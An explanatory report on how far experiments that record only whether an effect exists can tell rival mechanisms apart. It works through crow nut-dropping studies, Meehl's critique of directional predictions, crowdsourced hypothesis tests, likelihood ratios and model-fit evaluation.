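# Can experiments that only ask whether an effect is present tell rival mechanisms apart?

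## What does a present-or-absent experiment show?

In many experiments on behaviour, a researcher changes one thing in a person's or animal's situation, keeps the rest as steady as possible, and watches for a change in what the subject does. A difference in behaviour between the two conditions is an *effect*. If the researcher records only whether there is an effect, or only its direction, the experiment is a *present-or-absent test*.

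The rival theories usually concern the *mechanism* behind an effect, which is the internal process that turns what a subject receives into what it does. Researchers can't observe that process in an ordinary behavioural experiment, so they have to infer it from the behaviour. This is hard because two theories can disagree entirely about the process and still predict the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the psychologist Sara Shettleworth on the aim of research on animal minds, which is to discover "how they do what they do" and not just whether they can do something clever. A small study of crows illustrates how far an experiment that only detects effects can serve that aim.

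### Crows, walnuts and cars

*Do Crows Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers?* (Maple, 1974) describes a crow that a psychologist saw while driving through the campus of the University of California, Davis. The crow dropped a walnut on the street, flew up as cars approached, circled about 25 feet overhead while four or five of them passed over the spot, and then came back down. The walnut looked intact afterwards, but by then it was too far behind the psychologist's car to be sure. Four years later, a second report described a crow in Long Beach that waited for a car to shatter a palm fruit. Based on these two reports, writers on animal intelligence repeated for about twenty years that crows use cars as nutcrackers. *Do Nutcrackers Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers?* (Gorman, 2021) recounts this history.

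Cristol, Switzer and colleagues (1997), in *Crows Do Not Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers*, went back to Davis to test the claim. They watched two roads in the autumn and winter of 1995–96. Each observation began when a crow stood on the road with a walnut and a car was approaching in the same lane, and it ended when the car had passed, usually five to ten seconds later. They matched each of 200 such periods with a period without cars that had the same length and number of crows, on the same 50-metre stretch and within an hour. They reasoned that if crows use cars to open walnuts, crows should bring or drop nuts on the road more often when a car is approaching, and those that fly off should more often leave the nut behind.

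| What the crows did | Car approaching | No car |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived on the road with a walnut | 13 | 13 |
| Dropped a walnut onto the road | 16 | 19 |
| Left the road without the walnut | 13.6% of 235 departures | 18.5% of 92 departures |

The differences were either zero or slightly opposite to the prediction. No driver hit a walnut in any of the 200 periods with a car. Cristol and colleagues concluded that the crows were using the road's hard surface and that the cars were incidental. The birds also dropped walnuts on rooftops, pavements and empty car parks.

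The last row of the table shows a large effect: 235 crows left the road when a car was coming, and only 92 when none was. This isn't evidence of nutcracking, because crows have to get out of the way of cars in any case. An effect helps tell rival mechanisms apart only if it is more likely under one than under another.

### The null hypothesis and the significance test

Crows' behavior varies from one minute to the next, whether or not a car is present. It also depends on the hour, the season and the distance to the nearest walnut tree, so two sets of observations will nearly always differ a little. The *null hypothesis* is that this background variation accounts for the whole difference and that the factor under study (here the car) contributes nothing. In a *significance test*, the researcher calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if the null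 hypothesis were true. If it would occur less than one time in 20, the researcher by convention rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant.

The 26 arrivals split evenly, with 13 during periods with a car and 13 during periods without. Under the null hypothesis, a crow was equally likely to arrive during either kind of period, so the arrivals amount to 26 tosses of a fair coin. A split of 19 to 7 in either direction would have been significant, because splits at least that uneven come up about three times in 100. A split of 18 to 8 would not have been, because splits at least that uneven come up seven or eight times in 100.

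Such a result can occur even if cars do make a difference, as Bausman and Halina (2018) explain in *Not Null Enough*, a paper on how ecologists and psychologists argue from null hypotheses. The experiment may be too small to find a real effect, the measure too crude, or the sample a poor one. Much depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if there is one. Cristol and colleagues calculated the power of their tests, which few researchers do, and put it above 0.8 for all three comparisons. But that figure holds for an effect size of 25%, which they chose arbitrarily, and a test that needs a split of 19 to 7 will usually miss a mild preference. Their conclusion is narrower than their title. They ruled out that crows in Davis regularly do this on purpose, but could not rule out that a crow ever does.

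### What a positive result would have left standing

If the arrivals had split 22 to 4, we could have rejected the null hypothesis, along with the idea that Davis crows ignore traffic when they bring nuts to the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the test as a first step in deciding whether crows have learned to use cars or have a nut-dropping habit that evolved before cars existed. The result would have helped somewhat, because an evolved habit that took no account of traffic would not produce such a split.

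We still wouldn't know what process produced the split, though. A crow might understand that a heavy wheel will break a shell. Or it might have learned without understanding this, by operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because a reward has followed it. The bird once left a nut on the road, found it open after a car had passed, and left nuts there more often from then on. It might also have picked up the habit by feeding near other crows that already had it. If the positive result had come from the nuts left behind, fright alone would be enough to explain it, because a startled bird that drops its walnut to escape a car also leaves the nut in the car's path.

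The null hypothesis concerns background variation, not any of the rival mechanisms, so rejecting it doesn't help choose between them. Bausman and Halina object to researchers calling the simpler of two mechanisms "the null", because the statistical test doesn't evaluate that mechanism.

The positive result comes from crows elsewhere, in the Japanese city of Sendai. Nihei (1995), in *Variations of behaviour of Carrion Crows Corvus corone using automobiles as nutcrackers*, recorded 43 cases in detail over 21 months. Typically a crow put a walnut in front of a car waiting at a traffic light and ate the pieces after the car had driven over it. Nihei thought the behaviour was intentional. Nihei and Higuchi (2001), in *When and where did crows learn to use automobiles as nutcrackers?*, also saw crows move a nut a few centimetres when cars kept missing it. They used a questionnaire to trace how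 the habit spread. The earliest sightings were at a driving school in 1975, and over about twenty years the habit reached places some 5 km away. Crows had been dropping walnuts on the school's roads since the 1960s. Nihei and Higuchi think some of these crows probably happened to see cars crush the nuts and learned to put them where cars were likely to hit them.

The effect in Sendai is hard to doubt. But the story of how it began fits a crow that understands that wheels crack shells about as well as it fits a crow that repeats whatever last got it a meal. Nihei and Higuchi did not know how the habit passed from bird to bird.

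The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the general problem with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, a behavioural score can rule out some mechanisms and still be compatible with several others. A mechanism determines what an animal would do across a huge range of situations, but an experiment with two conditions samples only two of them, and a present-or-absent score records only whether they differed in the expected way. Mechanisms that would produce different behaviour in other situations can easily produce the same score in this one. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this the "many-to-one mapping problem" in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological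 and artificial intelligences*.

### Predictions, free parameters and auxiliary assumptions

Part of the trouble is that the Davis predictions specified so little. All three were *directional predictions*, meaning that they gave the direction of the difference (more with a car than without) but not its size. A *point prediction* would name a value or a narrow range, such as 40% of departing crows leaving their nuts when a car is coming. In the usual significance test, only the null hypothesis specifies an exact number, a difference of zero, and Bausman and Halina note that researchers do not expect to find a difference of exactly zero in nature. The researcher's own theory specifies only which side of zero the difference will fall on. Fright, conditioning and understanding are all consistent with a difference in the predicted direction, and the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory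 earns very little credit for getting only the direction right.

Researchers often don't predict a value because their theory contains *free parameters*, numbers that the theory leaves open and that researchers set by fitting the data. Bausman and Halina illustrate this with straight lines. The equation y = 2x + 3 has no free parameters, so it gives y = 5 at x = 1, and an observation of 9 counts against it. In y = mx + b, the slope m and the intercept b are free, so the equation doesn't predict a value for y until someone fixes them.

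Let x be 0 when no car is coming and 1 when one is, and let y be the percentage of departing crows that leave their nuts. The line y = mx + b reproduces the Davis figures exactly when b = 18.5 and m = −4.9. But an experiment with two conditions provides only two points, and b and m can be chosen to fit any two such points exactly. A theory of crow learning with an adjustable speed of learning and an adjustable level of caution may have much the same flexibility.

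A theory also needs help before it predicts anything at all. The help comes from *auxiliary assumptions*, further assumptions about the task, the measure or the subjects. The Davis study needed the assumption that a crow that uses cars will respond to the sight of one approaching. For Sendai that would have been a poor assumption. Of the 112 people who told Nihei and Higuchi that they had seen crows use cars, 91.1% had seen a crow put the walnut down beforehand, where wheels were likely to pass. Glassman and Banno (2024), in *American Crow Cracks Open Bivalve via Automobile*, watched a crow in California do something similar with what was probably a mussel. It set the shell on a road and flew up to a fencepost, and the first car came by within a minute and missed. The second did not. (They read this as support for deliberate use, while granting that the bird may just have been lucky.)

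A Davis crow with the same habit would have counted as evidence against the nutcracker hypothesis, because a nut it left during a gap in traffic would have been recorded as left with no cars present. This does little to support the hypothesis for Davis, since other crows there quickly steal any walnut left on the road, as Cristol and colleagues point out. But their null result tests the hypothesis only together with the assumption.

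The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, and philosophers named the problem after him. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they posited another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit.

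Researchers can sometimes check an auxiliary assumption separately. Carrion crows in Japan open walnuts by dropping them or leaving them for cars to crush, and how well dropping works depends on how tough the shells are. Suzuki, Saito and Mikami (2022), in *Seasonal differences in the toughness of walnut shells revealed by dropping experiments*, dropped walnuts from a height in October and in December and found that they broke more easily in December. Given this result, it makes sense to predict that crows will shift from using cars to dropping walnuts as winter goes on. Sato, Yagihashi and Mikami (2024), in *As the season progresses, Carrion Crows Corvus corone rely less on automobiles*, watched crows from October to January and found that they did.

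### Three questions about one result

A significance test addresses only whether an effect exists. In this case the effect does seem to exist, since dropping became more common as the season went on.

The result gives some support to the idea that crows are aware of the change in the shells. Sato and colleagues based their prediction on that idea, and the prediction could have failed but did not.

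The result doesn't support awareness over reward learning, because both would lead to the same rise. A crow that was aware of nothing about shells, and just did more of whatever had recently got it food, would also drop more in December, when more of its drops end in food.

A somewhat more detailed pattern of results helps, but not always enough. In *Nut-dropping behavior of Carrion Crows in Hakodate City, Hokkaido*, Ara, Mikami and Mikami (2018) often saw crows use cars at intersections rather than on straight roads, though the birds dropped nuts equally at both. A bird that drops nuts in fright has no obvious reason to favour intersections, so fright becomes a less likely explanation. The pattern doesn't count against reward learning, because cars slow down or stop at intersections. A nut there may well yield food more often, so a crow that learned from rewards would also end up there.

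It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next. Someone can take a significant difference as support for the theory, then take that support as a reason to reject rivals that nobody compared it with. The rest of this report is about whether a present-or-absent result can favour one mechanism over a named rival.

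## Why is predicting the right direction weak support for a theory?

A difference between two groups can go only one of two ways, so a theory that predicts only the direction will often be right by luck. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that a theory with no truth in it would pass about half of all such tests if the experiments were precise enough. More precise experiments would then make it easier to find support for a psychological theory, although one would expect them to make it harder.

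### Almost nothing is exactly zero

Meehl started from the claim that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is almost never true of people, because any two groups will differ, if only in the tenth decimal place. His example was a relation that nobody has a theory about, between how fast schoolchildren name colours and their fathers' religion. Religion is correlated with social class, which is correlated with vocabulary and with how keen children are to do well at school tasks. Perhaps children from churches with more ritual also pay more attention to colour. Children of two denominations would have exactly the same average speed only if all these influences were equal or cancelled out perfectly.

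Meehl also had data from a questionnaire that over 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors had filled in. He and his colleague David Lykken tested every pair of 45 variables, including sex, birth order, religion, college plans and interest in woodworking, and found that the two variables were significantly related in 91% of the pairs. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) gives slightly different totals for the survey (57,000 pupils, and 92% of 990 pairs) and more detail. For example, 83% of the Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of the Lutherans, and the proportion of Methodists who planned to become conservationists was nearly twice that of Baptists.

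Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship, from 0 for none to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. With 57,000 pupils, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant. So the 92% shows that relationships between variables are very common, but many of them may be small. The next step of the argument requires only small ones.

### The two urns

Suppose we draw a theory at random from all possible theories about some part of psychology, and an experiment at random from all possible experiments comparing two groups. We toss a coin to decide which group to call "experimental", and pretend that the theory predicts a higher score for that group. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, but there is nearly always some true difference between the groups, so the prediction will be right about half the time.

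The chance of getting a significant result in the direction a worthless theory predicts is therefore about half the experiment's power. It is 10% if the power is 0.2, 40% if the power is 0.8, and approaches 50% as the power approaches 1. The 5% significance level doesn't prevent this, because it limits how often researchers find a difference when none exists, and a difference nearly always exists.

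Meehl called this model preposterous because no real science is so bad that its predictions are no better than coin tosses. He wrote that even his grandmother's theories about people had some merit, so he expected psychologists' predictions of direction to succeed somewhat more than half the time in very precise experiments.

A correct directional prediction therefore adds little support for a theory. If power is perfect, a true theory that implies the direction passes every time and a worthless one passes half the time, so a pass is only twice as probable under the true theory. The support is weaker still against a rival mechanism that predicts the same direction for a different reason, as fright did for the Davis crows. That rival also passes every time, so a pass favours neither.

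Herbert Keuth, an early critic of Meehl, objected that researchers who set the significance level at 5% can't end up accepting a false hypothesis half the time. Swoyer and Monson (1975), in *Theory Confirmation in Psychology*, replied that Keuth had confused the theory with the statistical hypothesis that researchers derive from it. They imagined a theory that a substance in prunes changes a pregnant woman's hormones and makes a boy more likely. The statistical hypothesis is just that mothers who drink a lot of prune juice have a higher percentage of boys, which could be true even if the theory about hormones is completely wrong. The 5% level limits errors about the statistical hypothesis, so it doesn't rule out Meehl's claim that researchers would find support for a false theory half the time.

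### Why precision helps physicists

Swoyer and Monson used the same example to show the difference a numerical prediction makes. Psychologist A predicts only that the prune-juice drinkers will have a higher percentage of boys, while Psychologist B predicts that the percentage will be 25 points higher.

In a larger study, a smaller gap counts as a success for A. If a gap of 25 points is only just significant at first, a gap of about 8 points would be significant with ten times as many mothers, and a quarter of a point with 10,000 times as many. If the study is large enough, almost any gap above zero counts as a success.

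B's number has to lie within the range of values consistent with the data. In a small study, that range might run from −50 to +100 points, and B would be unlikely to fail. With 100 times as many mothers, the range shrinks to between 17.5 and 32.5. With 10,000 times as many, it shrinks to between 24.25 and 25.75, and a wrong theory would be very unlikely to predict a number in that range.

Physicists are usually in B's position. Their theory predicts a specific value, so a more precise measurement gives the theory more chances to fail. Meehl called this a paradox because both fields use much the same statistics, yet greater precision makes the test harder to pass in physics and easier in psychology.

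### Does the argument apply to real experiments?

The Minnesota pupils already differed in religion, family and hobbies when they took the survey. In a true experiment, the researcher assigns people to conditions at random, which removes any systematic difference between the groups beforehand. In 1967 Meehl conceded that his argument was "perhaps not quite as convincing" for experiments. He still thought it was strong, because nearly anything one does to people slightly changes their attention, arousal or mood. For example, people solve problems a little worse in a messy room. He was confident that, with a large enough sample, people who hadn't eaten for ten hours would differ in how well they named colours from people who had just had a full meal.

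By 1990 he had conceded more, writing that the rule that everything correlates with everything does not apply to pure experiments. Lykken and several graduate students thought this was too cautious. He still applied the rule to experiments in which the result depends on a trait participants already have, such as a test of whether news of a failed exam affects introverts and extraverts differently.

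This concession means we can't assume that a worthless theory would pass half the time in a well-run randomised experiment. If the true effect is exactly zero, the theory would pass only about 5% of the time. But random assignment shows only that the manipulation made a difference, and a manipulation usually does several things at once. If hungry people name colours faster, the result fits both a theory that hunger sharpens colour vision and Meehl's more mundane suggestion that hunger raises arousal, which speeds up most things.

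The concession doesn't apply to the crow study, because nobody assigned cars to the road at random, and matching the periods removed only the differences the researchers thought of.

### How big is the crud factor?

In the 1990 paper, Meehl called these background correlations the *crud factor*. He stressed that they are real relationships, not chance results of sampling. Their causes are mostly not the ones in the theory under test.

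Meehl also calculated how often a worthless theory would succeed in a study of ordinary size. If the average correlation between any two variables is 0.30, and a researcher divides people into a high and a low half on one variable, the halves will differ on the other by about 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Meehl found in several journals that a typical study had about 37 people in each group, which gives a power (the chance of detecting the difference) of about 0.64. A worthless theory with a randomly chosen direction would therefore succeed about one time in three, which is six or seven times the 5% that people usually have in mind.

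A lot depends on the 0.30. Meehl defended it by pointing out that the clinical scales of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire, typically correlate with each other at about 0.35 to 0.40. But those scales all come from one questionnaire, and he acknowledged that similar kinds of test tend to correlate partly because they are similar.

Later researchers have not settled how large the crud factor is. Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, traced the history of the concept and found that researchers often cite it to dismiss tiny but significant effects, but they did not estimate its size. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's "Crud Factor"*, used two large samples to look for a minimum in aggression research. Psychologists now mention 0.10 as a possible figure for some fields.

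If we put 0.10 into Meehl's calculation, a worthless theory succeeds about one time in eleven with 37 people per group, but nearly half the time with 1,000 per group. So the problem was probably milder in the small studies of Meehl's day than he suggested, and it is more serious in the very large datasets psychologists have now.

### The same hypothesis, tested in different ways

In Meehl's urns, the theory and the experiment both vary. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, kept the hypotheses fixed and varied only the experiments. They took five hypotheses, each supported by one unpublished study, and recruited 15 teams of researchers to design new tests. Up to 13 teams worked on each hypothesis, and there were 64 sets of materials in total, including the originals. The new designers were given the research question but not the predicted direction, and they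 didn't see one another's work.

More than 15,000 people in the United States then took part online, in two separate samples. The organisers randomly assigned each person to one version of each study, so any differences in results between versions weren't due to different kinds of people choosing them. The table gives the average effect for each hypothesis across all the designs and both samples. The first four figures are in standard deviations and the last is a correlation.

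| Hypothesis | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Negotiators who open with an extreme offer are trusted less | 0.82 |
| People who keep working when they don't need the money earn moral praise | 0.29 |
| Athletes' drug use seems worse if it breaks the sport's own rules than if it breaks the law | 0.05 |
| Most people say they have automatic prejudices | 0.00 |
| People who judge by moral rules rather than by consequences are happier | 0.04 |

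Landy and colleagues concluded from the average effects that the first two hypotheses had support and the other three did not. But for four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. This happened again for three of the five in the second sample. Even the narrowest range of effects, for the drug hypothesis in the second sample, ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations.

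Chance explains little of this variation. In the first sample, it accounted for between 1% and 24%, depending on the hypothesis. A lack of skill doesn't seem to explain it either. No team was consistently better at getting large effects, and the overall results barely changed when Landy and colleagues left out 18 sets of materials that other scientists had rated as poor.

The original materials reproduced the original result for all five hypotheses, including the three that failed overall. A researcher who repeated one of those three studies exactly would have found the effect again and might reasonably have felt reassured. In the prejudice study, the wording may partly explain this, because the original statements contained phrases such as "I sometimes" and "at times", which make it easy to agree.

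The direction of each result depended partly on an auxiliary assumption, that the team's scenarios and questions captured the idea in the hypothesis. A team that found the opposite of the prediction may just have written unusual questions. We can't infer from five hypotheses, all tested with online surveys, how common such reversals are in psychology as a whole. But these cases show that a significant result in the predicted direction can be repeatable and still depend on one researcher's choice of materials.

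### Surprising directions

The figure of one half is an average over everything in the urns. Keuth was right that a particular hypothesis can be much more or much less likely than that, so a directional prediction can be a good test. Trafimow (2023) argues in *The power of directional predictions in psychology* that the strength of the test depends on how obvious the prediction and the theory are, and on how good the auxiliary assumptions are.

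Most people would guess that extreme opening offers make the other side less trusting, so a theory of negotiation gains little support from predicting that finding. If a theory had predicted that extreme offers *increase* trust, and this had held across a dozen different designs, we would have to take it seriously, even though that prediction also gives only a direction.

Meehl (1978) argued in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that nobody would be impressed by a theory of climate that predicted some rain next April, or more rain in April than in May. A theory that correctly named the seven days on which it would rain would be much more interesting, and one that also got the number of inches right would be more interesting still. A correct prediction supports a theory more strongly the less likely it was to come true without the theory. Correct numbers therefore usually provide more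 support than correct directions, but an unlikely direction can also provide strong support, as it would if a theory correctly predicted more rain in Mumbai in April than in July, when the monsoon is at its height.

Asking people to forecast a result gives some idea of how obvious it is. Landy and colleagues showed their materials to 141 scientists and asked them to predict the effects. The average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the results. The scientists knew the hypotheses, so this doesn't show what they would have expected without knowing them, but forecasts from people who didn't know the theory could.

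Even a surprising result is limited evidence for a mechanism. Trafimow notes that directional predictions are also vulnerable to alternative explanations, and a surprising one may stop being surprising once somebody thinks of another mechanism that predicts it. Meehl remarked in 1967 that explaining an unexpected correlation takes only moderate ingenuity. Support is strongest when the known rivals predict the opposite direction. It is also stronger when the result holds with different materials, since some of the teams in the crowdsourced study found surprising directions that were probably due to their own questions.

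Swoyer and Monson suggested paying attention to the size of the difference as well as its direction, even if the theory doesn't predict the size. Suppose one group takes a new stimulant, another takes a placebo, and the groups happen to have different experimenters, one of whom wears a bright chartreuse tie. The tie might make people slightly anxious but is unlikely to make them very anxious, so a large difference in anxiety leaves fewer other explanations than a small one.

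### How the argument looks now

Almost sixty years later, the statistician Andrew Gelman reread Meehl's paper and came to think that its main point was the contrast with physics. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), he writes that he had always taken it for one more attack on significance tests, and that he thinks most readers missed the contrast too. Physicists test the model they are interested in and learn something when it finally fails, whereas psychologists test a null hypothesis they never believed and count its failure as support for a different idea.

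Gelman would like psychologists to respond by building the best models they can, expecting them to be wrong, and improving them as data come in. He doesn't want them to build theories like those in physics, because he thinks the mind is too complicated for such theories to fit.

One reader objected in a comment on the post that more data can also count against a directional prediction, because a large study is more likely to reveal a true difference in the opposite direction. This is correct, and Meehl noted in 1978 that as power increases, a worthless theory's chance of a significant result in the *wrong* direction also approaches one half. A precise experiment can therefore count against a bad theory, provided that people pay attention to results in the wrong direction.

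Meehl complained that reviewers of the research on a theory typically counted the significant results and, if seven studies out of ten had come out as predicted, called the theory fairly well supported. In his urn model with perfect power, a worthless theory would get at least seven out of ten right about one time in six.

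## How much more do numerical predictions reveal?

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one theory over another. It is the probability of the result under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, give the example of a friend known for pranks who tosses a coin that might have two heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so one head gives a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin. After five heads in a row, the ratio is 32 to 1.

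Whether we should believe in the trick also depends on how much we trusted the friend beforehand. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If we thought a fair coin was 100 times as likely as a two-headed one, then after five heads we should still think it about three times as likely.

### Two theories of one delay

In a hypothetical experiment, people press a button when a light comes on, sometimes with a distracting tone. Theory A is that the tone delays people in noticing the light, and it predicts a slowdown of 20 milliseconds (ms). Theory B is that the tone makes people restart their decision, and it predicts a slowdown of 60 ms. The measured average slowdown has a *standard error* of 10 ms, which means it typically differs from the true value by about 10 ms by chance.

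Suppose the researcher scores the effect as present if the measured slowing exceeds 16.45 ms, which is 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the tone made no difference, this would happen one time in 20. The measurement has about a 64% chance of exceeding this threshold if A is true, and is nearly certain to exceed it if B is true. A "present" result therefore favours B by about 1 to 0.64, or 1.6 to 1.

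With four times as many participants, the standard error halves to 5 ms and the threshold for a positive result drops to about 8 ms. If A is true, the study then has a 99% chance of a positive result, so that result favours B by only about 1.01 to 1. Ten such studies, all positive, would favour B by only 1.1 to 1. This is close to Meehl's paradox, except that both theories predict the right direction for a reason.

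An "absent" result would be much more informative. With the original standard error, it has a probability of 36% under A and less than one in 100,000 under B, so it would favour A by about 54,000 to 1. Supporters of A would probably still be disappointed, because they predicted an effect and didn't find one.

If the researcher reports the measured slowing of 25 ms, we can compare the theories by the heights of their bell curves at 25. The ratio of the heights is the relative chance of a measurement very close to that value under the two theories. Each height is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the theory's prediction in standard errors. The measurement is 0.5 standard errors from A's prediction and 3.5 from B's, so the ratio is e^((3.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e⁶, or about 400 to 1 in favour of A. With the smaller standard error, the distances double to 1 and 7, and the ratio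 is e²⁴, or about 26 billion to 1.

The 26 billion is too large to take literally, because a faulty timer is far more likely than that. But the 25 ms result, which slightly favored the wrong theory when scored only as "present", is overwhelming evidence against that theory when we keep the number.

### A theory that allows almost anything

Theory C has a free parameter. It allows any slowing from 0 to 200 ms and treats all these values as equally probable.

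| Result | Standard error 10 ms | Standard error 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| "Present", A against B | 1.6 to 1 for B | 1.01 to 1 for B |
| 25 ms, A against B | 400 to 1 for A | 26 billion to 1 for A |
| "Present", A against C | 1.4 to 1 for C | 1.03 to 1 for A |
| 25 ms, A against C | 7 to 1 for A | 10 to 1 for A |

At the first precision, a result of "present" slightly favours C over A, because most of the values C allows are far above the line. The measured 25 ms favours A, even though C allows it too, because A assigns about 68% of its probability to measurements between 10 and 30 ms and C assigns only about 10%. A theory's probabilities must add up to 1, so by spreading them over many other results, C leaves less for the range that includes 25 ms.

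A theory that allows a narrower range of results therefore gets stronger support when it is right, but it also risks stronger evidence against it. If the measured slowing had been 100 ms, the data would have favored C over A by about ten trillion to 1. With a standard error of 10 ms, the data could have favored A over C by at most about 8 to 1.

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view without this arithmetic. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled friends who admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler because these seemed to explain practically everything in their fields. He gave the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain both men's behavior. Popper thought this was a weakness. In his view, a good theory rules out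 some outcomes, and a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning we would have expected something else without the theory.

In terms of the likelihood ratio, a theory that rules out many results can give a high probability to the few it allows, and a risky prediction has a low probability under the alternatives. Popper rejected the idea that evidence makes theories more probable, but Bayesian comparison favors much the same kind of theory that he did.

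Jefferys and Berger analyzed the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. In 1921 the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, an opponent of relativity, put it at 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with a standard error of about 2. Einstein's theory predicted 42.9, and nobody could adjust that number. Rival explanations included the supposed planet Vulcan, a ring of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, and an exponent in Newton's law that wasn't exactly 2. Each of these had something adjustable, such as the mass of the ring.

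A single "fudged Newtonian" theory, which could produce a shift in either direction, represented the rivals to Einstein's theory. Its predicted shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, since much larger shifts would have noticeably disturbed other planets. The measurement was consistent with both theories but favoured Einstein's by 28.6 to 1. If astronomers had recorded only that the orbit was shifting forward, the ratio would have been about 2 to 1.

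### How much does the penalty depend on the assumed range?

This method's weak point is that someone has to decide how widely to spread the flexible theory's probability. The odds would favor A by 14 to 1 instead of 7 to 1 if C allowed slowings of up to 400 ms, but by less than 2 to 1 if C allowed only up to 50 ms.

For Mercury, Jefferys and Berger dealt with this by trying every width. The ratio never fell below 27.76 for a bell curve, and it stayed above about 15 for any symmetrical curve that falls away from zero. So someone who disliked the figure of 50 would still have had to accept fairly strong evidence for Einstein. The reaction-time example has no such protection, because someone who narrows C's range around 25 ms after seeing the result can remove A's advantage entirely.

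Philosophers also disagree about whether the ratio is the right measure. The law of likelihood, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, holds that evidence supports whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable, and that the ratio measures by how much. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (Error Statistics, 2014) rejects the law as an account of evidence and notes that its defenders generally restrict it to hypotheses that assign a definite probability to each result.

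The ratio compares two predictions, so it compares two theories fairly only if neither prediction depended on the result. If the measured slowing had been 40 ms, a theory made up afterward to predict exactly 40 ms would beat A by about 7 to 1.

### What a good fit must show

Psychologists with a theory like C often set its free parameter to whatever value fits best and report how good the fit is, rather than spreading the theory's probability over a range. Theory C then fits the 25 ms result perfectly, while A misses by 5 ms, so C looks like the better theory.

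Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that such a fit means little without three more pieces of information. The first is which results the theory could not have fitted. With a standard error of 10 ms, a measurement below 0 ms or above 40 ms would have been hard to reconcile with A, whereas C could have fitted anything up to 200 ms.

We also need to know how variable the data are, because noisy data don't firmly rule out the values that the theory can't fit. If the standard error had been 50 ms, the measured 25 ms would have favoured A over B by only 1.3 to 1.

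Finally, we need to know which other results were plausible. If distracting tones had slowed people by 15 to 30 ms in every earlier experiment, anyone could have guessed about 20 ms. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) suggested writing down two distributions before the experiment, one of the results the theory predicts and one of the results that are plausible in general. A theory faces a strong test if many plausible results lie outside its predictions.

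A very close fit can even be a bad sign, because a flexible model can fit chance variation in the data along with the real pattern. Wills and Pothos (2012), in *On the Adequacy of Current Empirical Evaluations of Formal Models of Categorization*, describe a case from research on how people sort things into categories. In a prototype model, people compare a new item with an average member of each category, while in an exemplar model they compare it with individual members they remember. One team favoured a prototype model because it came about 3 percentage points closer to the data than an exemplar model. Another team repeated the study, fitted both models to some of the responses and found that they predicted the remaining responses equally well.

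Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory in psychology seemed to have gained its support mainly from good fits and then led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that the development of a theory should begin with good fits but not end with them. They offered six counterexamples, three from psychology and three from other fields, including Kepler's work on the planets.

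In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three cases from outside psychology showed good practice, because it was clear what the theory ruled out and the data could easily have contradicted it. They found flaws in the three psychological cases and concluded that there might still be no real example.

The answer about Kepler is convincing, because an ellipse excludes most of the paths a planet could take. But it also makes the historical claim harder to refute, since any theory that succeeded through good fits will probably have ruled something out. Rodgers and Rowe also have a point about the early stages of research. A model that can't fit the data with any parameter values has a serious problem, and it's useful to find that out first.

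Some modellers now report their failures for this reason. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, a study of how people search for an object in a display, answers the complaint about too many free parameters with a sequence of models. It starts with simple versions that don't fit and adds one mechanism or adjustment at a time, so readers can see what each contributes. This is good evidence that the simpler versions are inadequate, but it doesn't show how many other results the final model could have fitted.

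### Predictions between a direction and a number

Many theories in psychology can't yet predict a value in milliseconds, but they may still predict more than a direction. One possibility is an ordering of several conditions. In a classic experiment from 1961, people learned six different ways of dividing eight objects into two groups, and some ways were harder to learn than others. Six problems can come in 720 different orders, so a theory that predicts the whole order correctly has passed a much harder test than one that predicts which of two problems is harder. (Some of the order may be obvious. If everyone can guess the easiest problem, 120 orders remain.)

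Wills and Pothos think researchers should compare models on orderings first and on numerical closeness second. They give an example of two models with the same total error, one of which predicts that a score will fall when it actually rises. Most theorists would prefer the other model.

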